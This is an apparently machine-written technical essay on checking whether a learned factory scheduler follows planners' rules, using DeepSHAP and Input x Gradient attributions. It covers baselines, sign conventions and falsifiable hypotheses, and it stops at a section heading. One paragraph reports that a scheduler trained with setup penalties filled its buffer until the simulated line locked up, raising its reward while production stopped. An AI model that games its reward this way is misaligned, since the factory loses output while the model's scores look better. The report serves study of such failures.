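# Testing domain rules about a learned scheduler with feature attributions

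## A learned scheduler and the rules people expect it to follow

Production scheduling means deciding which product a factory makes next, on which machine and when. Planners often use dispatching rules, such as "take the job with the earliest due date". Mathematical optimisation can do better, but mostly on small problems. A newer option is a learned scheduler, a trained model, usually a neural network, that reads the state of a production system and chooses what to make next. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) trains learned schedulers in two ways and compares them with classical dispatching rules. It reports that the learned schedulers perform as well or better, without the usual trade-off between short setup times and punctual delivery. The study leaves open how such a scheduler would interact with human experts.

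Those experts will expect any sensible scheduler to make the product whose stock is running out, and will want to know whether this one does. A rule of that kind, stated about the scheduler in the language of people who know the factory, is a domain hypothesis. No line of code in a neural network corresponds to the rule, so analysts often look for evidence of it in feature attributions. An attribution is a score for one input's contribution to one output of the model. If low stock of product 8 gets a large positive score whenever the scheduler picks product 8, the analyst counts that as evidence for the rule. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes using the same practice to check whether a controller of industrial compressed air has learned physically plausible responses.

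Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, applied the idea to a scheduler for a German household-appliance maker. They derived their rules from knowledge of the factory, the training objective and the recorded data, then looked for them in the attributions. Their preprint includes many of the numbers, so readers can check the conclusions.

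### From a state to a choice

The state is the list of numbers that describes the factory when the scheduler makes a decision. Each number is a feature, such as how long the stock of product 5 will last. An action is one of the scheduler's options, and the policy is the mapping from states to actions.

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm learns the policy from a reward that people write. The reward is a number that a simulator returns after every action. Over many simulated runs, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more total reward become more likely. The total usually counts later rewards a little less than early ones. The appliance scheduler was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

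What comes out of the network is one raw score per action, called a logit. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) gives the standard account of the next step, in which a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of action $i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If three products have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits changes none of the probabilities, so a logit is hard to interpret on its own. A product's logit can even rise while its probability falls, if another product's logit rises more. The scheduler then either draws an action at random with these probabilities or takes the most likely one.

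Engineers can also change the logits before they are converted into probabilities. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) explains that an action mask sets the logit of a forbidden action to negative infinity, so that its probability is exactly zero and the probabilities of the other actions rise to sum to one. If the third product in the example is masked, the probabilities of the other two become 0.73 and 0.27. So when the scheduler never makes a product, the network may have scored it low, or someone may have ruled it out beforehand.

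### The appliance line

Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth (2024) introduced the scheduler in *Reinforcement Learning for Two-Stage Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling* and named the manufacturer as Miele & Cie. KG. They report that the scheduler clearly beat a state-of-the-art genetic algorithm, a search method that combines and mutates candidate plans.

The line has two stages. A single pre-assembly station makes eight types of semi-finished product and puts them into a buffer of limited size. Four final-assembly stations take products from the buffer, each following its own fixed schedule. If the next product on a station's schedule is not in the buffer, the station stands idle until that product arrives. Workers may have to refit the pre-assembly station when it changes from one type to another, and this setup effort depends on which type follows which.

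The scheduler controls only the order in which the pre-assembly station makes its lots. With each action, it chooses a product type, and the station then makes 50 units of it. The factory's first aim is to avoid idle time at final assembly. Among plans that do so equally well, it prefers the one with the least setup effort. These aims conflict because long runs of one product save setup effort but let stocks of the other seven run down.

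Fischer and colleagues list these features in the state:

- for each product, the net demand over the next 24 hours, after subtracting what the buffer already holds;
- for each product, the net demand up to the end of the planning period, which is one working week;
- for each product, how long its stock in the buffer will last if the station makes no more of it;
- the fill level of the whole buffer;
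- for each product, a flag that is 1 if the station made that product last and 0 otherwise.

That makes 33 numbers. Setup effort is not among them, so the network has to infer it from the last-product flags.

The reward does not mention idle time either, although avoiding idle time is the first aim. Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024), in *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, a follow-up study on the same line, explain why. A bad choice leads to an idle station only some time later, and by then the training algorithm can hardly tell which choice was to blame. The designers therefore penalise an early warning sign, which they call criticality:

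$$\text{criticality} = \frac{\text{net demand for the next 24 hours}}{\text{time the stock will last}}.$$

It grows when demand rises or stock runs low. The full reward for one action is

$$r = r_{\text{crit}} + r_{\text{mgn}} - \alpha\, q,$$

where $r_{\text{crit}}$ is the (negative) term for criticality, $r_{\text{mgn}}$ is a further penalty when any product's stock will last less than 30 minutes, $q$ is the setup effort of the change just made, and $\alpha$ is the weight that the designers give to it. Criticality is not a feature. The network receives its two ingredients separately, and Fischer and colleagues assume that it has learned to combine them.

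### One switch, in numbers

The preprint illustrates the criticality rule with a short run of decisions in which the scheduler changes from product 5 to product 8. Each row shows the product the scheduler chose and that product's figures at the time.

| Product made | Net demand, next 24 h | Time the stock will last | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.522 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 1.098 |
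| 8 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.222 | 0.716 |

Product 5 has no net demand for the coming day, so its criticality is 0. Product 8 has 0.191 / 0.174 = 1.098. The scheduler goes over to product 8, and as the lots come in, the criticality of product 8 falls. This is just what a planner would hope to see. (The inputs are evidently scaled numbers rather than units and hours, so there is nothing special about a criticality of 1.)

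In the example's row for the switch, the preprint shows a 0 for the flag "last product was product 5", although the station had just made product 5. The label should probably say product 8, since the next two rows show the flag for product 8.

The rows give product 5's figures at one decision and product 8's at the next, but never both at the same moment. Where they show product 8's demand, it changes slowly, from 0.191 to 0.175 to 0.159. If it changed as slowly just before the switch, product 8 was already short when the scheduler made one more lot of product 5, which had no demand that day. Setup effort might explain the delay, but the four rows that illustrate the rule may still contain an exception to it.

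### The recorded decisions

The attributions come from one recorded run of the scheduler on synthetic data, which the researchers designed to resemble real production and then disguised to protect the company. The data frame has 103 rows, one per decision, though one figure's caption gives 113. It has 35 columns, but the 33 features and the chosen action account for only 34.

The scheduler made product 8 thirteen times and product 5 more than five times as often, so at least 66 of the 103 lots were product 5, including 33 in a row. Products 1 and 7 made up the rest. A fixed instruction to make product 5 every time would therefore agree with the scheduler in at least 64% of cases. From the order that Fischer and colleagues describe, the run seems to contain only six changes of product, which is very little data for testing any rule about when to switch.

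The scheduler never made products 2, 3, 4 or 6. Average net demand up to the end of the period was zero for products 3, 4 and 6 and close to zero for product 2. The scheduler may have learned not to make products that weren't needed, but an action mask could also explain why it never made products 3, 4 and 6. The scheduler in the batch-size study has a mask that bars any product no longer needed before the end of the planning period. Fischer and colleagues do not mention a mask, but if it was on during their run, the scheduler could not have made those three products, whatever the network's logits were. The network would also have learned little about such cases in training. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) shows that no gradient, the signal by which training corrects a score, flows through the logit of a barred action.

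The attribution software could not handle the original network, so Fischer and colleagues built a copy with the same structure and transferred the weights. The copy disagreed with the original in five cases, which they put down to noise from the rebuilding. This explanation is a bit odd, because the same weights in the same structure should give the same logits. A mask missing from the copy or random draws from the original's probabilities could produce such mismatches, but the preprint does not establish the cause.

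### What "the rule is confirmed" can mean

Suppose the attributions come out as the planner hoped, with low stock of product 8 counting towards making product 8. Someone who then announces that the rule is confirmed could mean any of these:

1. The output for product 8 varies with its stock in the direction that the rule gives.
2. The policy follows the rule across the states that the factory can get into.
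3. The policy follows the rule because of the reward.
4. The rule is good for the factory.

An attribution describes only how the output varies, and only at the states for which someone calculated it. The meaning of this score depends on the method.

Fischer and colleagues sometimes go further. When a hypothesis matches the attributions, they write, "we conclude that the AI system operates how we expected", which is a claim about the policy. They also want explanations to include the reward, and they borrow a distinction between zero-order explanations, which connect inputs to outputs, and first-order explanations, which include the agent's objective. But they acknowledge as a limitation that the attribution methods are mainly correlative and give no evidence of causal effects. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates the questions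 more carefully, treating an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions as three different things to explain.

To infer the scheduler's policy from its output, an analyst needs states that are demanding tests of the rule. A recorded run is a poor source of them because the scheduler's own earlier choices produced the states in that run. A scheduler that keeps enough of every product in stock will rarely face two products that are both about to run out, so the record will contain little evidence of what it does then.

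It is even harder to show that the reward was the cause, because it was not the only thing that shaped the policy. In the batch-size study, Müller and colleagues describe a first training stage with a stricter mask that allowed only the three most urgent product types. This mask made the scheduler practise on urgent products before it had to learn from the reward to leave the others alone. Separating these influences would require retraining with a different reward or mask and comparing the resulting policies, and an attribution for a single trained network cannot replace that comparison. In the original scheduler paper, Müller and colleagues did vary individual elements of the algorithm and one setting of the reward, but they looked at the effect on the overall solution.

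Judging whether the rule serves the factory requires looking at the plans' idle time and setup effort, and the batch-size study has the most telling evidence. With lots of 10 units, a scheduler first learned to avoid idle time. After setup effort was added to the reward, it began filling the buffer with unused products until the simulated line locked up. Nearly every step carries a penalty, so a run that ends early collects fewer penalties, and the total reward rose even though production had stopped. Lots of 50 did not have this problem, and all ten training runs met the study's final criterion. But even among successful runs, a higher reward does not always mean a better plan. Plans with lots of 40 had no idle time and an average setup effort of 208, against 228 for lots of 50, which makes them better by the factory's two aims. Their average total reward was worse, at −348 against −319,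 on a scale that the researchers had adjusted for lot size.

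## How DeepSHAP and Input x Gradient calculate an attribution

Fischer and colleagues calculated their attributions with DeepSHAP, from the SHAP software library, and Input x Gradient, from the Captum library. The two methods can give the same feature opposite signs, even for a scheduler that follows the planner's rule exactly. An analyst therefore has to know how each method calculates a score before treating its sign as evidence.

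### The Shapley value

DeepSHAP quickly approximates the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on the Shapley value, treating the features as the players and the model's output as the proceeds.

Suppose a network scores a product by its criticality, abbreviated here as demand / buffer. In the state being explained, demand and buffer are both 0.2, so the score is 1. The calculation also needs a reference state, say one with demand 0.1 and buffer 0.5, where the score is 0.2. The attributions for the two features must add up to the difference of 0.8.

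Start at the reference and switch the features to their actual values one at a time:

- If demand goes first, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the buffer then takes it to 1. Demand gets 0.2 and the buffer gets 0.6.
- If the buffer goes first, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and demand then takes it to 1. The buffer gets 0.3 and demand gets 0.5.

There is no reason to prefer either order, so each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is +0.35 for demand and +0.45 for the buffer. The two values sum to 0.80.

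With more features the procedure is the same. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the output when the features in a subset $S$ have their actual values and the rest have the reference's. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the sum is the average change in output from adding feature $i$, over all orderings.

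Analysts usually compare with many reference states, the background data $D$, and average over them:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} f(x_S, r_{\bar S}),$$

where $f$ is the output, $x_S$ are the actual values of the features in $S$, and $r_{\bar S}$ are the reference's values for all the others. Lundberg and Lee start from a slightly different $v(S)$, the expected output given the features in $S$, and arrive at this kind of average by assuming that the features are independent. (When they aren't, the mixture can be a state that the factory never reaches, such as one with two last-product flags switched on.)

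The appliance scheduler has 33 features, so there are about 8.6 billion feature subsets for each reference state, far too many to evaluate one by one.

### How DeepSHAP gets there faster

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). DeepLIFT runs the network once on the state and once on the reference, and computes how much each neuron's value differs between the runs. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the output's difference among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the features.

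Write $\Delta x$ for the difference in a neuron or feature $x$, and $C(x \to t)$ for the part of the difference in the target $t$ that DeepLIFT credits to it. The multiplier is

$$m(x \to t) = \frac{C(x \to t)}{\Delta x}.$$

It is like a slope, but measured over the whole step from the reference to the state. Multipliers combine from layer to layer by a chain rule. If the features $x_i$ feed neurons $y_j$, which feed the output $z$, then

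$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\; m(y_j \to z).$$

Two rules give the multipliers for single steps. In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a function with one input, such as a neuron's activation function, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input. For example, a neuron might output 0 for inputs up to 10 and the excess over 10 for larger inputs. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 11, the output changes by 1, so the multiplier is 1/11 and the contribution is 11 × 1/11 = 1. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the features.

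DeepSHAP's scores only approximate Shapley values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) explains that the Rescale rule is exact for the activation function itself but then passes the result back as if everything before it were linear. For example, suppose a network's score is the smaller of two stocks, 1 and 3, and the reference for both is 0. The Shapley value gives each stock half the credit, but the Rescale rule gives all of it to the stock of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and here splits the credit equally, as the Shapley value does.

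Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on the intermediate steps. In the criticality example, the difference is small. If a network computed the ratio by subtracting logarithms and then taking the exponential, the Rescale rule would give about +0.345 and +0.455 instead of +0.35 and +0.45. Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem by copying the structure and weights of their scheduler. But their recommended workflow also allows a stand-in network with newly trained weights when the original weights are missing. The stand-in's DeepSHAP scores could differ from the original's even if the two networks made the same decision every time.

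### One average reference or many references

Lundberg and Lee's original Deep SHAP used a single reference, the average of the inputs. Chen and colleagues corrected this. They proved that getting the Shapley values for a set of background data requires calculating the scores against each background state separately and then averaging them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also calls a single average baseline incorrect for non-linear models.

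The correction can change a sign. Suppose the example has a second reference, with demand 0.1 and buffer 0.1, and the state stays at (0.2, 0.2). Against this reference, the Shapley values are +0.75 for demand and −0.75 for the buffer. The buffer's value is negative because the actual stock is higher than the reference stock. Averaging the scores over both references gives the buffer (0.45 − 0.75) / 2 = −0.15. Averaging the two references first gives (0.1, 0.3), against which the buffer scores +0.25.

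### Gradients

Input x Gradient comes from a simpler family of methods. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the actual state, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Input x Gradient multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$R_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The slope of criticality is 1 / buffer = 5 with respect to demand and −demand / buffer² = −5 with respect to the buffer. Multiplying each slope by its input's value, 0.2, gives attributions of +1.0 and −1.0, which sum to 0. They sum to 0 at every state because demand's attribution always equals the criticality and the buffer's always equals its negative.

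Both gradient methods depend on the slope at a single point, which can mislead when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Input x Gradient has the same problem, as Shrikumar and colleagues say explicitly, because multiplying a slope of 0 by the input still gives 0. Fischer and colleagues are therefore wrong to list the ability to detect this saturation as a "huge benefit" of Input x Gradient over the plain gradient. Input x Gradient can also mislead when a neuron has a threshold. The neuron with the threshold of 10 has an output of 1 at an input of 11, but Input x Gradient gives the input a score of 11.

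Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids both problems by collecting slopes along the straight line from a reference $x'$ to the state:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the example, Integrated Gradients gives about +0.305 for demand and +0.495 for the buffer. These are close to the Shapley values, but Integrated Gradients follows one direct path from the reference to the state, while the Shapley value averages over every order of changing the inputs. With the two stocks of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the stock of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one method's answer over the other's.

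### What the scores add up to

Two properties help to sort these methods.

Completeness means that the scores sum to the output at the state minus the output at the reference, or minus the average output over the background data if there are many references. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Linearity means that if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

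The table gives the scores at the state (0.2, 0.2), with the reference (0.1, 0.5) for the methods that use one. The DeepSHAP row is for a network that calculates the ratio through logarithms.

| Method | Demand | Buffer | Sum | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +0.35 | +0.45 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| DeepSHAP, Rescale rule | +0.345 | +0.455 | 0.80 | yes | for weighted sums of the network's outputs |
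| Integrated Gradients | +0.305 | +0.495 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Plain gradient | +5 | −5 | 0 | no | yes |
| Input x Gradient | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | no | yes |

Three of these methods divide the same 0.80 in different ways, so completeness alone doesn't single out a method. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that also gives nothing to missing features and never lowers a feature's score when its contribution to the model grows. Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness results, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims. They supply four replacements, one of which combines linearity and completeness with two further conditions. All these theorems start from properties that someone considers desirable,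 and none establishes whether the scores help a planner judge a scheduler.

A planner who asks why the scheduler made product 8 usually wants to know why it chose product 8 rather than, say, product 5. By linearity, the analyst can subtract product 5's scores from product 8's to get attributions for the difference between their logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

### Why the buffer changes sign

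In the example, the buffer's Shapley value is +0.45 and its Input x Gradient attribution is −1.0. Both are consistent with the rule that low stock is a reason to make the product.

The sign of a Shapley value is relative to the reference. The buffer's stock is below the reference stock, which raises the score, so its Shapley value is positive. For a feature with a positive value, the Input x Gradient attribution has the same sign as the slope. The buffer's attribution is therefore negative, because slightly more stock would lower the score. In a linear model, a feature with weight $w$ has a Shapley value of $w(x - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the feature's average in the background data, and an Input x Gradient attribution of $wx$. The two differ by $w\bar x$, which is the same at every state.

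In the published results, Input x Gradient gave product 5's own stock a score of −0.17 for the output "make product 5", while DeepSHAP gave positive scores to *low* stock of product 5. Fischer and colleagues rightly take both as support for the criticality rule, although the negative score looks like evidence against making the product. An analyst who compared only the signs in a table of average scores would wrongly report a conflict. The sign of a DeepSHAP score means little until one knows whether the feature was above or below its reference.

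### Features that are zero

Input x Gradient gives a feature a score of 0 whenever the feature's value is 0, however much the output depends on that feature.

This is a serious problem for the last-product flags because, at any decision after the first, one flag is 1 and the other seven are 0, so Input x Gradient gives those seven a score of 0. If the network makes product 8 less likely because the station did not make it last, the flag for product 8 is 0 and gets no score. DeepSHAP can give that flag a negative score because the flag is 1 in some of the background states. Fischer and colleagues find such a pattern for product 8 with DeepSHAP, which Input x Gradient could not have shown.

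Input x Gradient gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. In the recorded run, the four products that the station never made had an average net demand of zero for the next 24 hours, and three of them also had an average of zero up to the end of the planning period. The flags for all four stayed off too, except perhaps at the first decision. If net demand can't fall below zero, 11 of the 33 state features therefore scored zero for practically the whole run. The preprint lists the ten highest-ranked features for each of the eight products, and none of the 11 appears, but this doesn't show that the scheduler ignores them. DeepSHAP would also give these features scores of zero if its background data came from the same run, because their values wouldn't differ from the reference. If the background states came from a week in which the factory needed product 4, that product's features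 could get a nonzero score.

Shrikumar and colleagues say that Input x Gradient implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. For the appliance line, this would be a state with no demand, no stock and no last product, in which criticality is 0 / 0. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they explained an image classifier with an all-zero reference. Dark regions got low scores because dark pixels have values near zero. The bias went away when they used 1,000 reference images instead.

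An inactive flag's score of 0 also depends on how the engineers coded the feature. Had they coded the flags as −1 and +1, with the network adjusted so that its outputs stayed the same, an inactive flag would get minus half the old slope instead. Changing only the unit doesn't affect the score. For example, going from hours to minutes multiplies the value by 60 and divides the slope by 60. Fischer and colleagues note that Input x Gradient is sensitive to scaling, but the danger is in moving the zero point, which happens in common steps such as subtracting the mean from every feature. DeepSHAP uses differences between feature values, so moving the zero point leaves its scores unchanged.

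### Logit or probability

Before running either method, the analyst has to choose which output to explain and should record the choice. For a scheduler, the output is either a product's logit or its probability.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit, because scores on a probability shrink when the probability is close to 0 or 1. But a logit ignores the other products. If a feature adds 0.6 to the logits of all eight products, each logit gets a score of +0.6 and no probability changes. Their remedy is to subtract the average over all $n$ outputs:

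$$C'_{i} = C_{i} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} C_{j},$$

where $C_i$ is the feature's contribution to the logit of product $i$. In this case every score becomes 0, as it should.

For a probability, the comparison with the other products is already in the slope:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i\Bigl(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the slope of product $i$'s logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the products' logits, so a feature that raises product $i$'s logit can still get a negative score.

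Fischer and colleagues do not say which output they explained, but their tables suggest that it was the eight probabilities. These always sum to 1, so a feature that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. For any one feature, the Input x Gradient scores for the eight products must then sum to 0, provided that they are averaged over the same decisions. For example, the demand for product 5 up to the end of the planning period has scores of −0.062 for product 1, +0.025 for product 3, +0.08 for product 5, −0.011 for product 7 and −0.028 for product 8, and its scores for the other three products are smaller than 0.0001. The sum is +0.004, which could be due to rounding alone because the score for product 5 has only two decimals. The scores of other features that appear in several of the lists also seem to sum to about 0, although the lists have only ten entries per product.

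Logits might come close to balancing too, so this isn't proof. But the largest score for product 2 is about 0.00000005, which is natural for a product with a probability near 0 and would be very strange for a logit. The scores in the tables are almost certainly attributions for probabilities, and the averages seem to cover the same decisions for all eight products. These conclusions apply only to Input x Gradient, since the preprint shows the DeepSHAP results as plots.

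### Which background data, and how much

DeepSHAP also needs background data, and different background data can give a different explanation of the same decision. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that analysts ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 67-year-old man's risk of dying. His age and sex account for most of the high prediction when he is compared with the general population, but they hardly matter when he is compared with other men over 60, and he may have no cause for concern.

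An analyst could compare the scheduler's decision to make product 8 with all the states in the run, or only with those in which the station had just made product 5. If the decision also follows product 5, the last-product flags score zero in the second comparison, and the other scores show what else distinguished that state from the others. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers can't interpret the scores without knowing which one the analyst used.

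The mix of states also matters. At least 64% of the decisions in the recorded run were for product 5, so a random sample of states from that run will mostly have product 5's flag on. If the flag is on in 64% of the background, a linear model with weight $w$ on the flag gives it a score of $+0.36w$ when it is on and $-0.64w$ when it is off. With a balanced background, the scores would be $+0.5w$ and $-0.5w$. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues for balancing both the background data and the cases to be explained, because the choice of cases also affects the overall ranking of features.

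Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how the amount of background data affects SHAP scores. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would die, then explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random background sets and recalculated all the scores with SHAP's explainer for deep networks. At the time, SHAP's documentation suggested that a background size of 100 was enough.

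| Measure | 100 background samples | 1,000 background samples |
|---|---|---|
| Summed variance of scores, platelet count | 325.33 | 23.21 |
| Summed variance of scores, age | 153.31 | 11.21 |
| Agreement on the exact order of features (1 = identical) | 0.432 | 0.644 |
| Agreement on which quarter of the ranking each feature is in | 0.868 | 0.924 |

Using ten times the data cut these two variances about fourteenfold, but cut the variance for heart rate only fivefold. If the variances are sums over all the explained patients, as in the study's formula, the platelet figure implies that the size of a patient's score typically varied by about 0.16 from one background sample to another, which is a lot for an output between 0 and 1. With 1,000 samples, the typical variation was about 0.04.

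The rough ranking was fairly stable with only 100 samples, but the exact order was still unreliable with 1,000. The top and bottom of the ranking were steadier than the middle. Yuan and colleagues advise using as much background data as computing time allows, up to the whole training set. Computing time grows in proportion to the amount of background data. They tested only one dataset and one network, so their figures shouldn't be applied to a scheduler.

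The appliance study cites this work but does not state a background size. If the background came from the recorded run, it had at most 103 states, and successive states in a run resemble each other, so they hold less information than 103 independent ones. Using all of them would remove sampling randomness but would not make the run more representative. DeepSHAP works with even a single reference, so Fischer and colleagues are too strict in concluding that it is only applicable where there is a larger dataset. The researchers here also had a simulator that could generate more states. They report that the scheduler trained on six randomly drawn weeks with different demand and buffer sizes. States from all six would have made a broader background, and repeating the calculation with several samples would have shown how much the scores varied.

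### Averaging over decisions

Both methods produce one score per feature for each decision. To rank the features, an analyst has to combine the scores from many decisions. If a feature scores +0.4 at one decision and −0.4 at another, its signed average is 0 and its average absolute score is 0.4. The signed average can hide a strong feature because positive and negative scores cancel, but the absolute average loses the direction.

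The signed average of a feature's SHAP values can be nearly useless for ranking features. If the explained states also serve as the background data, these averages sum to 0 across all features, and in a linear model each one is 0. SHAP rankings therefore normally use absolute values, as Yuan and colleagues do. The Input x Gradient tables in the appliance study give signed numbers, so a feature's position in them is not comparable with its position in the DeepSHAP plots. The plots are captioned only as ordered by average importance.

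Input x Gradient gives a flag zero attribution whenever it is off, which also pulls its signed average toward zero, especially if the flag is rarely on. Product 8's flag was on at about 13 of the 103 decisions, so its average over the whole run is about an eighth of its average when on. Product 5's flag was on about two-thirds of the time, so if the two flags had equal effects when on, product 5's would still score about five times as high. Averaging each flag's attributions only over the decisions where it was on would avoid this.

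### Checking the software

Since library versions can differ in their defaults and in the layers they support, an analyst should record the versions of SHAP and Captum along with the other choices, and can check what the installed version does:

- For DeepSHAP, add up the scores for one decision. The total should equal the output minus the average output over the background data. If it equals the output minus the output at the *average background state*, the software is using a single average reference. In the example with two references, the correct total is 0.40 and the single-reference total is 0.67.
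- For Input x Gradient, look up a feature whose value is 0. Its score must be 0, and if it isn't, some earlier step has probably shifted the inputs.
- For both, explain a small linear model with known weights. DeepSHAP should return $w(x - \bar x)$ and Input x Gradient should return $wx$.

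## Writing a domain rule so that attributions could contradict it

Attributions can test a rule only if some pattern of scores would count against it, and the analyst has to work out which pattern before seeing the scores. Fischer and colleagues took this requirement from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), whose *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* argues that attempts to explain neural networks rely too much on intuition and attractive pictures. Many such explanations lack a null outcome, the result to expect if the explanation is wrong. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that researchers who inspect a plot by eye can see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test.

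Research on reinforcement learning has already produced claims that are hard to contradict. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims about trained agents that rested on saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as a heat map over an image. They found 46, only three of which came with more direct experimental evidence. One claim was that a game-playing agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute this.

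### The two hypotheses

Fischer and colleagues state two hypotheses about the appliance scheduler, one for each aim in its reward:

- Criticality: high net demand for a product, or low stock of it, favours making that product. But if another product has higher demand or lower stock, the scheduler should switch to it. The current product's last-product flag, high demand and low stock then count against making it again.
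- Setup effort: having just made a product favours making it again. The scheduler may therefore continue with a product that has high stock and low demand, as long as no other product is critical. If having just made a product counts *against* making it again, a different product should be critical, and the scheduler should make that one next.

The analyst has to translate these rules into attribution signs to find out what would contradict them. The table does this for the output "probability of making product X", leaving out the exemptions. For DeepSHAP, "high" and "low" are relative to the background data.

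| Feature | Rule that predicts a sign | DeepSHAP | Input x Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net demand for X | criticality | + if high, − if low | +, or 0 if there is no demand |
| Stock of X | criticality | + if low, − if high | − |
| Flag "X was made last" | setup effort | + if on, − if off | + if on, 0 if off |
| Net demand for another product | criticality | − if high, + if low | −, or 0 if there is no demand |
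| Stock of another product | criticality | − if low, + if high | + |
| Flag "another product was made last" | setup effort | − if on, + if off | − if on, 0 if off |
| Fill level of the whole buffer | neither | no prediction | no prediction |

The predictions from other products' features are weaker than those from X's own, because a feature that raises the probability of product 5 must lower the sum of the other seven probabilities but could still raise one of them.

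The table also treats the two demand features alike, which the preprint does not always do. When high end-of-period demand for product 1 counted against making product 5, Fischer and colleagues took this as support for the criticality rule. When the same feature counted towards making product 8, they said that the 24-hour demand matters most for criticality. Either reading of "demand" is reasonable, but the analyst has to choose one before seeing the attributions.

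### Exemptions that allow either sign

Once the exemptions are included, the table's firmest predictions disappear. If the flag for product 5 gets a positive score for making product 5, that supports the setup rule. If the score is negative, another product was presumably critical, and the scheduler was right to move on. Low stock of product 5 may favour making it, as the criticality rule predicts, but if high stock favours making it, the scheduler was presumably avoiding a setup. Over all states together, the two rules allow either sign for a product's own demand, stock and flag.

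The rules predict the sign of the flag's attribution score once the analyst splits the decisions by whether another product is critical. The flag for X should favour making X when no other product is critical, and count against it when one is. A negative score in the first group or a positive score in the second would contradict the pair of rules.

This split requires a cut-off for "critical", which the preprint doesn't give. Its examples show why one is needed. To illustrate the setup rule, Fischer and colleagues show four decisions in which the scheduler keeps making product 5, whose criticality falls from 0.887 to 0.732. Their examples for the criticality rule include a decision to continue with product 8 at a criticality of 0.875. The situations are practically the same. In both, the product had just been made and was still in demand, so both rules predict that the scheduler would continue,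 and neither example can distinguish between the rules.

A summary plot over all decisions doesn't show the split. For each feature, it has one dot per decision, placed by the attribution and coloured by that feature's own value, so it doesn't show how critical the *other* products are. Suppose product 5's flag gets a negative score at six decisions. The scheduler obeys the pair of rules if those are exactly the decisions where another product is critical, but violates it if no other product is critical at any of them. The flag's row of dots could be identical in both cases. Drawing a separate plot for each group would solve the problem, as would colouring each dot by the highest criticality among the other products.

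Average scores also hide the split. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of attributions inside language models, notes that averaging can even create an agreement that doesn't hold in individual cases.

### "Despite" and "because of"

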